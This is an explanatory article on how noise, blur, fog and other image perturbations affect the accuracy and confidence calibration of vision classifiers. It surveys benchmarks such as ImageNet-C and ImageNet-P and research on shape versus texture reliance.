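# Image perturbations, the robustness of vision models, and the reliability of their confidence

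## What do robustness and calibrated confidence mean for a vision model?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat and dog, or benign and malignant. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to a large collection of labelled images. For each picture, the network returns a class and a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the chance that the class is right. Both the class and the number can be wrong when the picture is noisy, blurred, badly lit or taken with an unfamiliar camera. Robustness means that the class stays correct on such pictures, and calibration means that the number matches how often the network is correct.

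### From pixels to a confidence score

The network receives the image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Many recent systems split this work between two models. A vision foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on a large, varied set of images, turns the image into a long list of numbers called an embedding, and a smaller classifier works from the embedding alone. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems of this kind built on OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2. With or without this split, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, and they have no fixed sum.

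A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, $\hat p = \max_k p_k$. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition, which is the usual one, and much of the later work on calibration builds on that paper.

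Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the model answers "cat" with 84% confidence. If the cat logit rises to 5, the confidence rises to 94%, and at 7 it is 99%. Small changes in the logits can therefore change the confidence a lot. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) traced many overly confident predictions to this fast growth of the exponential. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it returned a digit with 91% confidence.

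The softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and sum to 1, so they look like probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that answers with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time, so this has to be measured.

### Clean, shifted and out-of-distribution images

Clean images, which make up an ordinary test set, resemble the training data in subject, type of camera and lighting. A perturbation is any change to an image that leaves its correct label the same, and a corruption is a perturbation that visibly degrades the image, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. Shifted images differ systematically from the training data but still show one of the known classes.

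Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The distribution of images, $p(x)$, changes, but the rule that links an image to its label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, though few of the training photographs may show one in fog. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes several causes: developers train a model on daytime pictures and then run it at night, a faulty camera starts producing blurred frames, or a vehicle meets more rain or fog than its designers planned for. Sampling bias can have the same effect before anything in the world changes, because some conditions are too expensive or dangerous to photograph in quantity.

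Out-of-distribution (OOD) images, as the term is used here, show something that belongs to none of the known classes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a Chinese traffic sign in front of a detector built for the European market. The appearance of new classes is called semantic shift, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats it as independent of covariate shift. For a system that has no bicycle class, a bicycle is a semantic shift, familiar objects at night are a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

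Accuracy and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, are meaningful on shifted images, where the classifier can be right or wrong, but not on OOD images, where every answer it can give is wrong. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports both measures on shifted inputs, but on OOD inputs examines only whether the model's predictions become less certain.

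Papers differ in what they call out-of-distribution (OOD). *COOkeD* (2025) counts shifted images of known classes as in-distribution because a classifier should be able to handle them. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies "OOD" to any departure from the training distribution, including covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the label for photographs of skin lesions with ink marks, though the ink does not change the diagnosis. A claim that a method "works on OOD data" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

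Whether a corruption counts as covariate shift can be a matter of judgement, because the rule from image to label stays constant only while the picture still shows the labelled object. If a photo of a cat is so blurred that nobody could name the animal, it is doubtful whether "cat" is still the correct label. Evaluations generally keep the original label by convention, however strong the corruption.

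### Three notions of robustness

"Robust" has several meanings too, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes three of them with formulas. Let $f(x)$ be the class the network gives image $x$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of clean images and their labels $(x, y)$. Ordinary accuracy is then $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$.

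**Corruption robustness** is average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Corruption robustness is how often a model answers correctly when a random corruption is applied to a random image. The corruption is not chosen to fool that model. Ideally, each corruption is weighted by how often it occurs in the world, so the right mix depends on where the model will be used. A mix heavy in fog and snow suits a car, while compression matters more for a service that handles uploaded photographs. Corruptions change the image but not the task, and *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) singles out this feature as making corruption benchmarks useful for controlled comparisons.

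**Prediction stability** is the model's agreement with itself under a set $\mathcal{E}$ of small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x))\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ might shift the image sideways by a pixel or brighten it slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this quantity "perturbation robustness". We call it prediction stability, since "perturbation" already covers every change that preserves the label. The comparison doesn't use the true label $y$, so a classifier that answers "toaster" to every image is perfectly stable. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to the embedding by measuring how far it moves when the image is edited, again without using labels.

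**Adversarial robustness** is accuracy under the worst small change that an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

The attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to the pixels, and the budget $b$ limits its size. Read literally, this formula has the attacker choose one pattern for all images together. In practice researchers mean something harsher. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models, count an image as a success only if the network classifies it correctly under every change in the allowed set $\Delta$:

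$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for all } \delta\in\Delta\big)$$

Now the attacker may tailor a different pattern to each image, so this figure can never be higher than the one above it. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run strong attacks and report the model's accuracy under them, which is only an upper bound because a better attack might lower it further.

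Even models trained to resist attacks are much less accurate under attack than on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 30 such models for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their accuracy averaged 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under a standard battery of attacks that could shift each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range. The lower figure is a poor forecast of how such a model would do in fog, because fog, unlike these attacks, is not optimised to cause errors.

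A model's accuracy can change little under a perturbation even when many of its predictions change, and this is easy to overlook. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, compare the prediction on each clean image with the prediction on its perturbed copy and sort the pairs by outcome. A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right, stay the same, or change to a different wrong one. If 12 of 100 images go from right to wrong, 8 from wrong to right, and 5 from one wrong answer to another, accuracy falls by only 12 − 8 = 4 points, but the predicted label changes on 12 + 8 + 5 = 25 images. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would miss most of these changes, but a user watching the model's answers flicker on a video feed would not call it robust.

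### Calibration and error detection

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the observed frequency of correct answers. Of 100 images that it classifies at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat P$ the confidence. If only 60 of the 100 are right, the model is overconfident; if 95 are, it is underconfident. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

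An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of 1990s design with a 110-layer one on small photographs in 100 classes. The five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. This supported a general belief that modern networks are badly calibrated, until Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some of the newest architectures at the time were among the best calibrated.

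The probability in the definition is taken over a distribution of images, so calibration is a property of a model and that distribution together. A model that is calibrated on clean photographs may be miscalibrated on foggy ones. A single prediction can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated, because it is either right or wrong.

A calibrated model can also be useless. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model which ignores the image and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, it would state 10% confidence every time and be right 10% of the time, so its confidence couldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

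Error detection is the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC), where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network scored 93%, but its wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. The scores would have worked well for deciding which answers to check first, but reading that 80% as the chance of being right would have been badly misleading.

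A model can detect its errors well without being calibrated, because error detection depends only on the order of its confidences. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) illustrates this with a perfectly calibrated model and a copy whose confidences are all shifted. The copy is no longer calibrated, but the order of its predictions is unchanged, so it detects errors exactly as well as the original.

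Calibration and error detection conflict to some degree. Calibration requires answers at 80% confidence to be a mixture, four right to one wrong, while for error detection the answers at any given confidence would ideally be all right or all wrong. A model could satisfy both perfectly only by giving confidence 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. The softmax makes a confidence of 0 impossible, because the largest of $K$ probabilities is never below $1/K$. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found this conflict in practice. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, reduced overconfidence but made the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap more. However, the same work reports that calibration and error detection can improve together.

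### Why a system in use needs both

A robust model makes few errors, and reliable confidence shows which of its answers to distrust, so that another system or a person can take over. In examples from Guo and colleagues, a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently predict whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic system should hand uncertain cases to a doctor.

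Neither robustness nor calibration makes up for the lack of the other. A model might classify 900 of 1,000 foggy images correctly but state 99% confidence in every answer. Its operator would expect about 10 errors and get 100, and the confidence scores would not show which answers were wrong. A second model that classifies 600 correctly and states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated on these images, but a rule that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human would send them all.

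Systems often accept a prediction when its confidence reaches a threshold and reject it otherwise. Wei and colleagues construct a case of two images, both classified correctly when clean, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. At a threshold of 0.8, the system accepts the first prediction and rejects the second. After a perturbation, if the confidences and outcomes are listed in the same order, the first image is still classified correctly, with a confidence of 0.6, and the second is misclassified, with a confidence of 0.8. The system then rejects the correct prediction and accepts the wrong one. Average confidence falls only from 0.75 to 0.70, while accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

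Ideally, as Ovadia and colleagues put it, a model's certainty would decline along with its accuracy as the images move away from the training data. Robust models might come closer to this. If fog barely changes a network's logits, its answers and confidences both stay near their clean values, and its calibration on clean images should largely survive. But accuracy depends only on which logit is the largest, while confidence depends on how far that logit exceeds the rest. A change in design or training could therefore preserve the order of the logits and still leave the gap between them quite wrong. Only experiments can show whether vision models that keep their accuracy on shifted images also give better-calibrated confidence on them.

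## Which perturbations degrade vision models in use?

The air, the lens, the sensor, and the software that compresses and resizes the file can each degrade an image in a different way before it reaches a vision model. Some of the largest measured drops in performance, though, come from undamaged images that show an object at an odd angle or against an unusual background.

### From the scene to the stored file

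The standard set of degraded images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet's validation photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, making 75 degraded copies of each photograph. Software generates the copies, so researchers can compare models on the same corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 types, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four other types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

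The table lists the 15 types roughly in the order in which an image meets them.

| Stage | Corruption | Cause | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Snow | Snowfall in front of the object | Adds streaked random flakes and whitens the picture |
| Scene | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | Blends in photographs of ice |
| Scene | Fog | Water droplets in the air | Blends in a random cloud pattern |
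| Scene | Brightness | Strength of daylight | Lightens every pixel |
| Optics and motion | Defocus blur | Lens out of focus | Averages pixels over a disk |
| Optics and motion | Frosted glass blur | Textured window or panel | Swaps nearby pixels at random |
| Optics and motion | Motion blur | Fast-moving camera | Averages pixels along a line |
| Optics and motion | Zoom blur | Camera moving rapidly towards the object | Averages several enlarged copies |
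| Sensor | Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel |
| Sensor | Shot noise | Light arriving as separate photons | Draws a random photon count for each pixel |
| Sensor | Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets random pixels to extreme values |
| Processing | Contrast | Lighting, or the object's own colour | Moves every pixel towards the average |
| Processing | Elastic distortion | Stretching or squeezing of small regions | Shifts pixels by smoothly varying random amounts |
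| Processing | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | Shrinks the picture and enlarges it again |
| Processing | JPEG compression | Saving space | Stores the picture at low quality |

Fog shows how much such an imitation can leave out. In real fog, droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and add whitish light from the surroundings. The usual model of this is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

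where $J$ is the object's colour without fog, $A$ the colour of the fog, $\beta$ its density and $d$ the distance to the object. If half of an object's light gets through 50 metres of fog, a quarter gets through 100 metres. ImageNet's photographs come without distances, so the cloud pattern in ImageNet-C fades near and far objects alike. Brightness is one-sided as well, since the software only lightens pictures. Night enters the benchmark indirectly, through the noise that cameras produce in dim light.

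Defocus, motion and zoom blur all replace each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. They differ only in which neighbours count, which are a disk for defocus blur, a line for motion blur, and points spread outwards from the centre for zoom blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite 2016 experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which training a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to handle the others.

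Even a perfect sensor would record noise in dim light. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, its count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. That is 1% of the signal with 10,000 photons and 10% with 100. The camera's electronics add more noise, which the Gaussian noise perturbation imitates.

Later processing mostly removes detail. JPEG divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and stores the finest patterns with the least precision. Resizing also removes detail, and it happens before almost every prediction because many classifiers accept only a small, fixed image size, often 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide then loses most of its detail even when everything works as intended.

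ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from the light JPEG compression of every file. Noise, motion blur and drops on the lens would all degrade the images from a delivery robot's camera at once in the rain at dusk.

### Damage by type

Any ranking of the 15 types depends on how strong the designers made each one. The severity levels have no common unit across types, so severity 3 for fog can't be equated with severity 3 for JPEG. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow for this by dividing a network's error on each type by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same type. The resulting figures are for comparing networks, so a high figure does not mean that the type is especially harmful.

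By 2019, better networks had improved least on noise, elastic distortion and frosted glass blur. On clean images, ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet, had an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55 with AlexNet's error set to 100. On the same scale, averaged over five severities, its error was 57 on brightness, 66 on fog and 71 on contrast, but 80 to 83 on the three kinds of noise, 85 on elastic distortion and 89 on frosted glass blur. ResNet-50 therefore kept nearly its full advantage on brightened pictures but avoided only about a tenth of AlexNet's errors on frosted glass. Changes in brightness, fog and contrast leave the small patterns in a picture more or less in place, although fainter, while noise, elastic distortion and frosted glass scramble them.

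ImageNet-C leaves out some of the changes that degrade vision models most. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) uses about 7 million rendered images of computer-modeled objects in front of photographed backgrounds, with 50 objects in each of 54 categories. Each factor had a usual value, such as an upright pose, that dominated the training images. The tests used new objects and changed one factor at a time.

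They did this with 11 pretrained models, including CLIP and several vision transformers, which are networks that relate all parts of an image to one another. Each model learned the 54 categories twice, once by training only a new last layer and once by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost when a factor changed from its usual value.

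| Factor changed | Last layer only, average | Fine-tuned, average | Fine-tuned, smallest to largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 | 46.4 to 56.4 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 | 9.8 to 44.7 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 | 16.5 to 24.7 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 | 2.8 to 17.7 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 to 14.6 |

The fine-tuned models correctly classified 82.7% of new objects in the usual setting, so a loss of 50 points leaves them right about a third of the time. Changes in pose hurt every model. The models differed far more in how well they handled changes in background, and the worst there was MAE, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that reconstructing whole images makes a model attend to the background as well as the object.

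They also suggest why changes in position and lighting colour did so little harm. Developers routinely shift and recolour training pictures, which takes almost no effort, but software can't turn a photographed chair around by moving pixels. Their tests with more varied training data fit this idea. All the gaps shrank as more of the training pictures departed from the usual setting, but the gaps for pose and size were still large when half of the pictures did so. When only some categories varied in training, very similar categories also benefited, but hardly any others did.

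Their conclusion that fine-tuning makes models less robust is weaker than it looks, because it depends largely on one model, MAE. Fine-tuning raises the average accuracy loss over all five factors from 19.8 to 20.4 points, but for the other ten models it falls from 21.0 to 19.4. With only its last layer trained, MAE was right on just 21% of objects in the usual setting, so it had little accuracy to lose. Pose is the one factor for which fine-tuning increased the loss even without MAE.

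### Scanners, stains and hospitals

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, identify differences in patients, imaging protocols and equipment as sources of perturbation built into medical datasets. The brightness values of an ordinary MRI scan have no fixed physical unit, so the same tissue can look lighter on one machine than on another. Pathologists dye thin slices of tissue before examining them, and the shades of purple and pink vary with the laboratory's recipe and the slide scanner. Using a model at another hospital can change all of this at once. It can also change more than image quality, including which patients appear and how common each disease is.

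How much a change of colour degrades a vision model depends on how much the model relies on colour, which seems to vary by field. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measured how far models depend on shape, colour and texture by suppressing them in a controlled way. Models for everyday photographs depended most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more strongly on texture. If this is right, no single ranking of perturbations can hold for all three fields. A change of stain should harm a pathology model more than a similar change of tint harms a model for everyday photographs, and blur should be a particular problem in satellite images.

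### Why networks fail where people do not

People cope with many of these corruptions far better than networks do. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a comparison by Dodge and Karam in which people outperformed networks under noise and blur, even after the networks had trained on those corruptions. Two common explanations concern the parts of a picture that a network uses.

Several perturbations obscure or remove fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light and dark (low spatial frequencies) to stripes a pixel or two wide (high spatial frequencies). In most photographs, the broad patterns carry most of the contrast. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it swamps the fainter, fine patterns first. Blur and pixelation remove fine patterns, and JPEG compression discards many of them.

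Coarse structure survives noise because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise. Averaging $n$ pixels with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so if each pixel is off by about 20 grey levels, the average of a block of 16 is off by only about 5. The outline of a cow remains clear after such averaging, but the texture of its hide may be gone. A classifier that depends on the hide will therefore fail at much lower noise levels than one that depends on the outline. In line with this, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that Multigrid networks, which process an image at several scales side by side in every layer, resisted noise noticeably better than ResNets, although they were slightly less accurate on clean images.

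The second explanation is that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, rely more on surface texture than on overall shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) proposed this and tested it with pictures whose shape and texture came from different objects. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes some of these pictures, including a cat's silhouette covered in elephant skin, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always named the shape, while the four networks tested tended to answer "elephant", "can" and "clock".

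A training experiment linked texture to corruption robustness. The same group repainted ImageNet's photographs in the style of various paintings, which keeps the shapes and scrambles the textures. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that adding these pictures to ResNet-50's training reduced its average corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. This is only moderate support for the texture account, because the repainted pictures also made the training data more varied, which might have helped on its own.

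*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* disputes this account, but its findings are compatible with the result from the elephant-skinned cat because the two tests measure different things. The cat image shows which cue prevails when shape and texture are both strong and conflict, while suppressing a cue, as the paper does, shows how much accuracy depends on that cue when nothing contradicts it. A network might rely mostly on shape to classify ordinary photographs and still label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. The suppression test seems the closer match for corruptions, since blur weakens texture without replacing it with another.

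"Shape" also includes both local edges and their overall arrangement. A network can respond to short pieces of edge, such as the curve of an ear, without responding to how they fit together. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes to disrupt the overall figure while preserving the local outlines, and found that networks were insensitive to the change. Baker, Wilder and Elder (2024), in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase of shape features*, describe an outline as a sum of waves running around it. Slow waves give the general form, and fast waves add small bumps. They found that people are much more sensitive than networks to the slow waves. This result is separate from the point about fine image detail, because the waves describe the outline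 and even a blurry picture can contain fast ones.

The weakness may come more from training than from a fixed limit of the networks. Doshi (2025) studied contour integration, which means grouping aligned pieces of edge into one long line. Standard CNNs trained to recognise objects did not do this, but they could learn to with additional training.

### Over 200 networks compared with people

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the broadest recent test in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, the team systematically altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which preserved the object's inner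 details but destroyed its usual outline. Human volunteers and more than 200 networks, of many designs and training methods, then had to identify the objects.

No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever only the overall silhouette remained. A follow-up experiment used outlines of animals and objects filled with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed completely and labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles, chain mail or roundworms.

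Networks trained on images together with text, such as CLIP, generally came much closer to people, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only cue left. More varied training data therefore does not seem to have removed the problem.

The dpa-AFX report connects these results with driving in fog and at dusk, when people rely on rough silhouettes. That connection is plausible, but it is an inference from black cut-outs on plain backgrounds. Fog leaves some inner detail and colour, which a network may still use. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that many tests have concentrated on the external contour, although inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially when an object is seen from an unusual angle. That study used 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures,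 seen from many viewpoints, and it too describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are.

If networks are fragile because they make too little use of overall shape, training that favours shape should make them more robust. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2026) reports both greater use of shape and greater robustness when a network's training is modelled on the way human vision develops. This is better evidence than a comparison between existing models, which differ in many ways at once. But a single training method can change both texture use and robustness without one causing the other.

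### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

Texture and shape explain little about a failure that the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (2026) describes, which involves sharp, well-lit pictures and no classification at all. Many robots, drones and vehicles judge distance with two cameras mounted side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has moved sideways between them, a shift called the disparity. The distance is then

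$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the disparity. Nearby points shift a lot and distant points very little.

This works only if the software matches the right points, and on a striped surface many points look identical. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 20 centimetres apart. A fence post with a disparity of 10 pixels is then 20 metres away. If the posts repeat every 10 pixels and the software matches one post with its neighbour, the disparity becomes 20 pixels and the fence appears to be 10 metres away. Matching the post with the neighbour on its other side would make the fence appear much farther away than it is.

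Sara Rampazzi's group at the university, working with two universities in Japan, found this weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in neural networks. Regularly spaced objects such as the stripes of a fence can cause the error without anyone intending it, so it is an ordinary reliability problem. The group also showed that an attacker could cause it on purpose by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A small pattern in the right place made the perception system underestimate the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

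The attack shows that the error can be large enough to matter, but it is weak evidence of how often real fences cause it, because an attacker can choose the pattern and its position. Estimating the natural risk would require recordings from ordinary roads.

The remedy also differs from the usual one for corruptions, which is to train on more examples of the problem. For conventional algorithms, the researchers changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid selecting a wrong match. For neural networks, they modified the models themselves to respond differently to these patterns. They tested both fixes in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test site.

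## How is robustness to perturbations measured?

The most direct measure of corruption robustness is a model's average error on corrupted images. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five severities, which gives 75 error rates per model to average. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes the difficulty of the corruptions, the model's accuracy on clean images and the accuracy it loses on corrupted ones. Researchers have devised several scores to separate these.

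### Corruption error and relative corruption error

The standard score compares each model with AlexNet, the network from 2012. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that model $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption error as

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over the 15 corruption types. It is expressed as a percentage, with AlexNet scoring 100%, and lower scores are better.

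The division adjusts for some corruptions being much harder than others. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet misclassified 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of brightened images. Halving the first error rate would lower a plain average much more than halving the second, but the division makes both count equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, but the choice still affects the result. With an always-wrong baseline, the mCE would be the plain average error.

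A low mCE may only mean that a model is more accurate than AlexNet on all images, clean ones included. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each model's clean error first and compares how far the errors rise:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

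The relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 types. The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example for a single corruption, with errors in percent:

| Model | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 433 |
| New model | 23.9 | 40 | 55 | 75 | 85 | 92 | 347 |

The corruption error is 347/433, or about 80%. Summed over the five severities, the new model's error rises by 347 − 5 × 23.9 = 227.5 and AlexNet's by 433 − 5 × 43.5 = 215.5, so the relative corruption error is 227.5/215.5, or about 106%. The new model is more accurate than AlexNet at every severity, but it loses more accuracy overall when images are corrupted.

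Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a more accurate model starts with a lower error, which leaves more room for it to rise. If the corruption erased the pictures completely, both models would err almost every time. AlexNet's error would rise by about 56 points and the new model's by about 76, giving the new model a relative score of 135%. A relative score somewhat above 100% on a harsh corruption is therefore weak evidence that a model is fragile.

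The real ResNet-50 resembled this invented model. In 2019 its mCE was 76.7 and its relative mCE was 105.0. The smaller ResNet-18 scored 84.7 and 103.9, and VGG-19, an older design, scored 88.9 and 122.9. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from higher overall accuracy. Some newer designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a large network derived from ResNet, scored 62.2 and 80.1.

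Scores have fallen a long way since then. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces the successor to DINO v2 and compares foundation models by training a simple classifier on each model's embeddings of clean ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, DINOv3 scored 19.6 and DINO v2 24.1. Two models trained on images paired with text, PEcore and SigLIP 2, scored 22.7 and 30.0. Whether these figures are mCE or plain error rates, they are far below ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 and its average error of about 61%. Clean accuracy explains little of the difference among the new models. SigLIP 2 was right on 89.1% of clean photographs and DINO v2 on 87.3%, but DINO v2 did better on the corrupted ones.

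### Flip probability

Prediction stability needs a different test, and Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P for this purpose. It turns each photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, with ten kinds of small change. In most kinds, each frame slightly alters the one before, for instance by sliding the picture one pixel to the left. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $F_i$ is the number of times that the answer changes from one frame to the next in sequence $i$, the flip probability is

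$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

If a model classifies five successive frames as "cat, cat, dog, cat, cat", its prediction changes at two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 50%. For the two kinds of noise, each noisy frame is made from the clean photograph rather than from the previous frame, so its prediction is compared with the one for the clean frame. The same five predictions would then give 25%, because only one of the four noisy frames is classified differently from the clean one.

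A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. When the frames gradually changed in scale, ResNet-18 switched its prediction at 15.6% of steps and AlexNet at 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate was 66%. ResNet-50's flip rate averaged 58% over the ten kinds of change.

Models rank differently by stability than by mCE. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 but a better mean flip rate, 66.9 against 72.8. Hendrycks and Dietterich left predicted probabilities out of the measure because networks differ in calibration. A model whose confidence varies widely from frame to frame can therefore have a perfect flip rate, as long as its top answer stays the same.

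### Effective robustness

One model might fall from 80% accuracy on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair to show why neither the final accuracy nor the drop is enough to compare models. The comparison also requires knowing how accurate an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy would be on the shifted images.

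They estimated this from a collection of 204 ImageNet models. For the 78 models trained on the standard data without any special effort at robustness, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on several sets of new photographs almost perfectly. If $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that this trend predicts for a model with clean accuracy $a$, the effective robustness of a model is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

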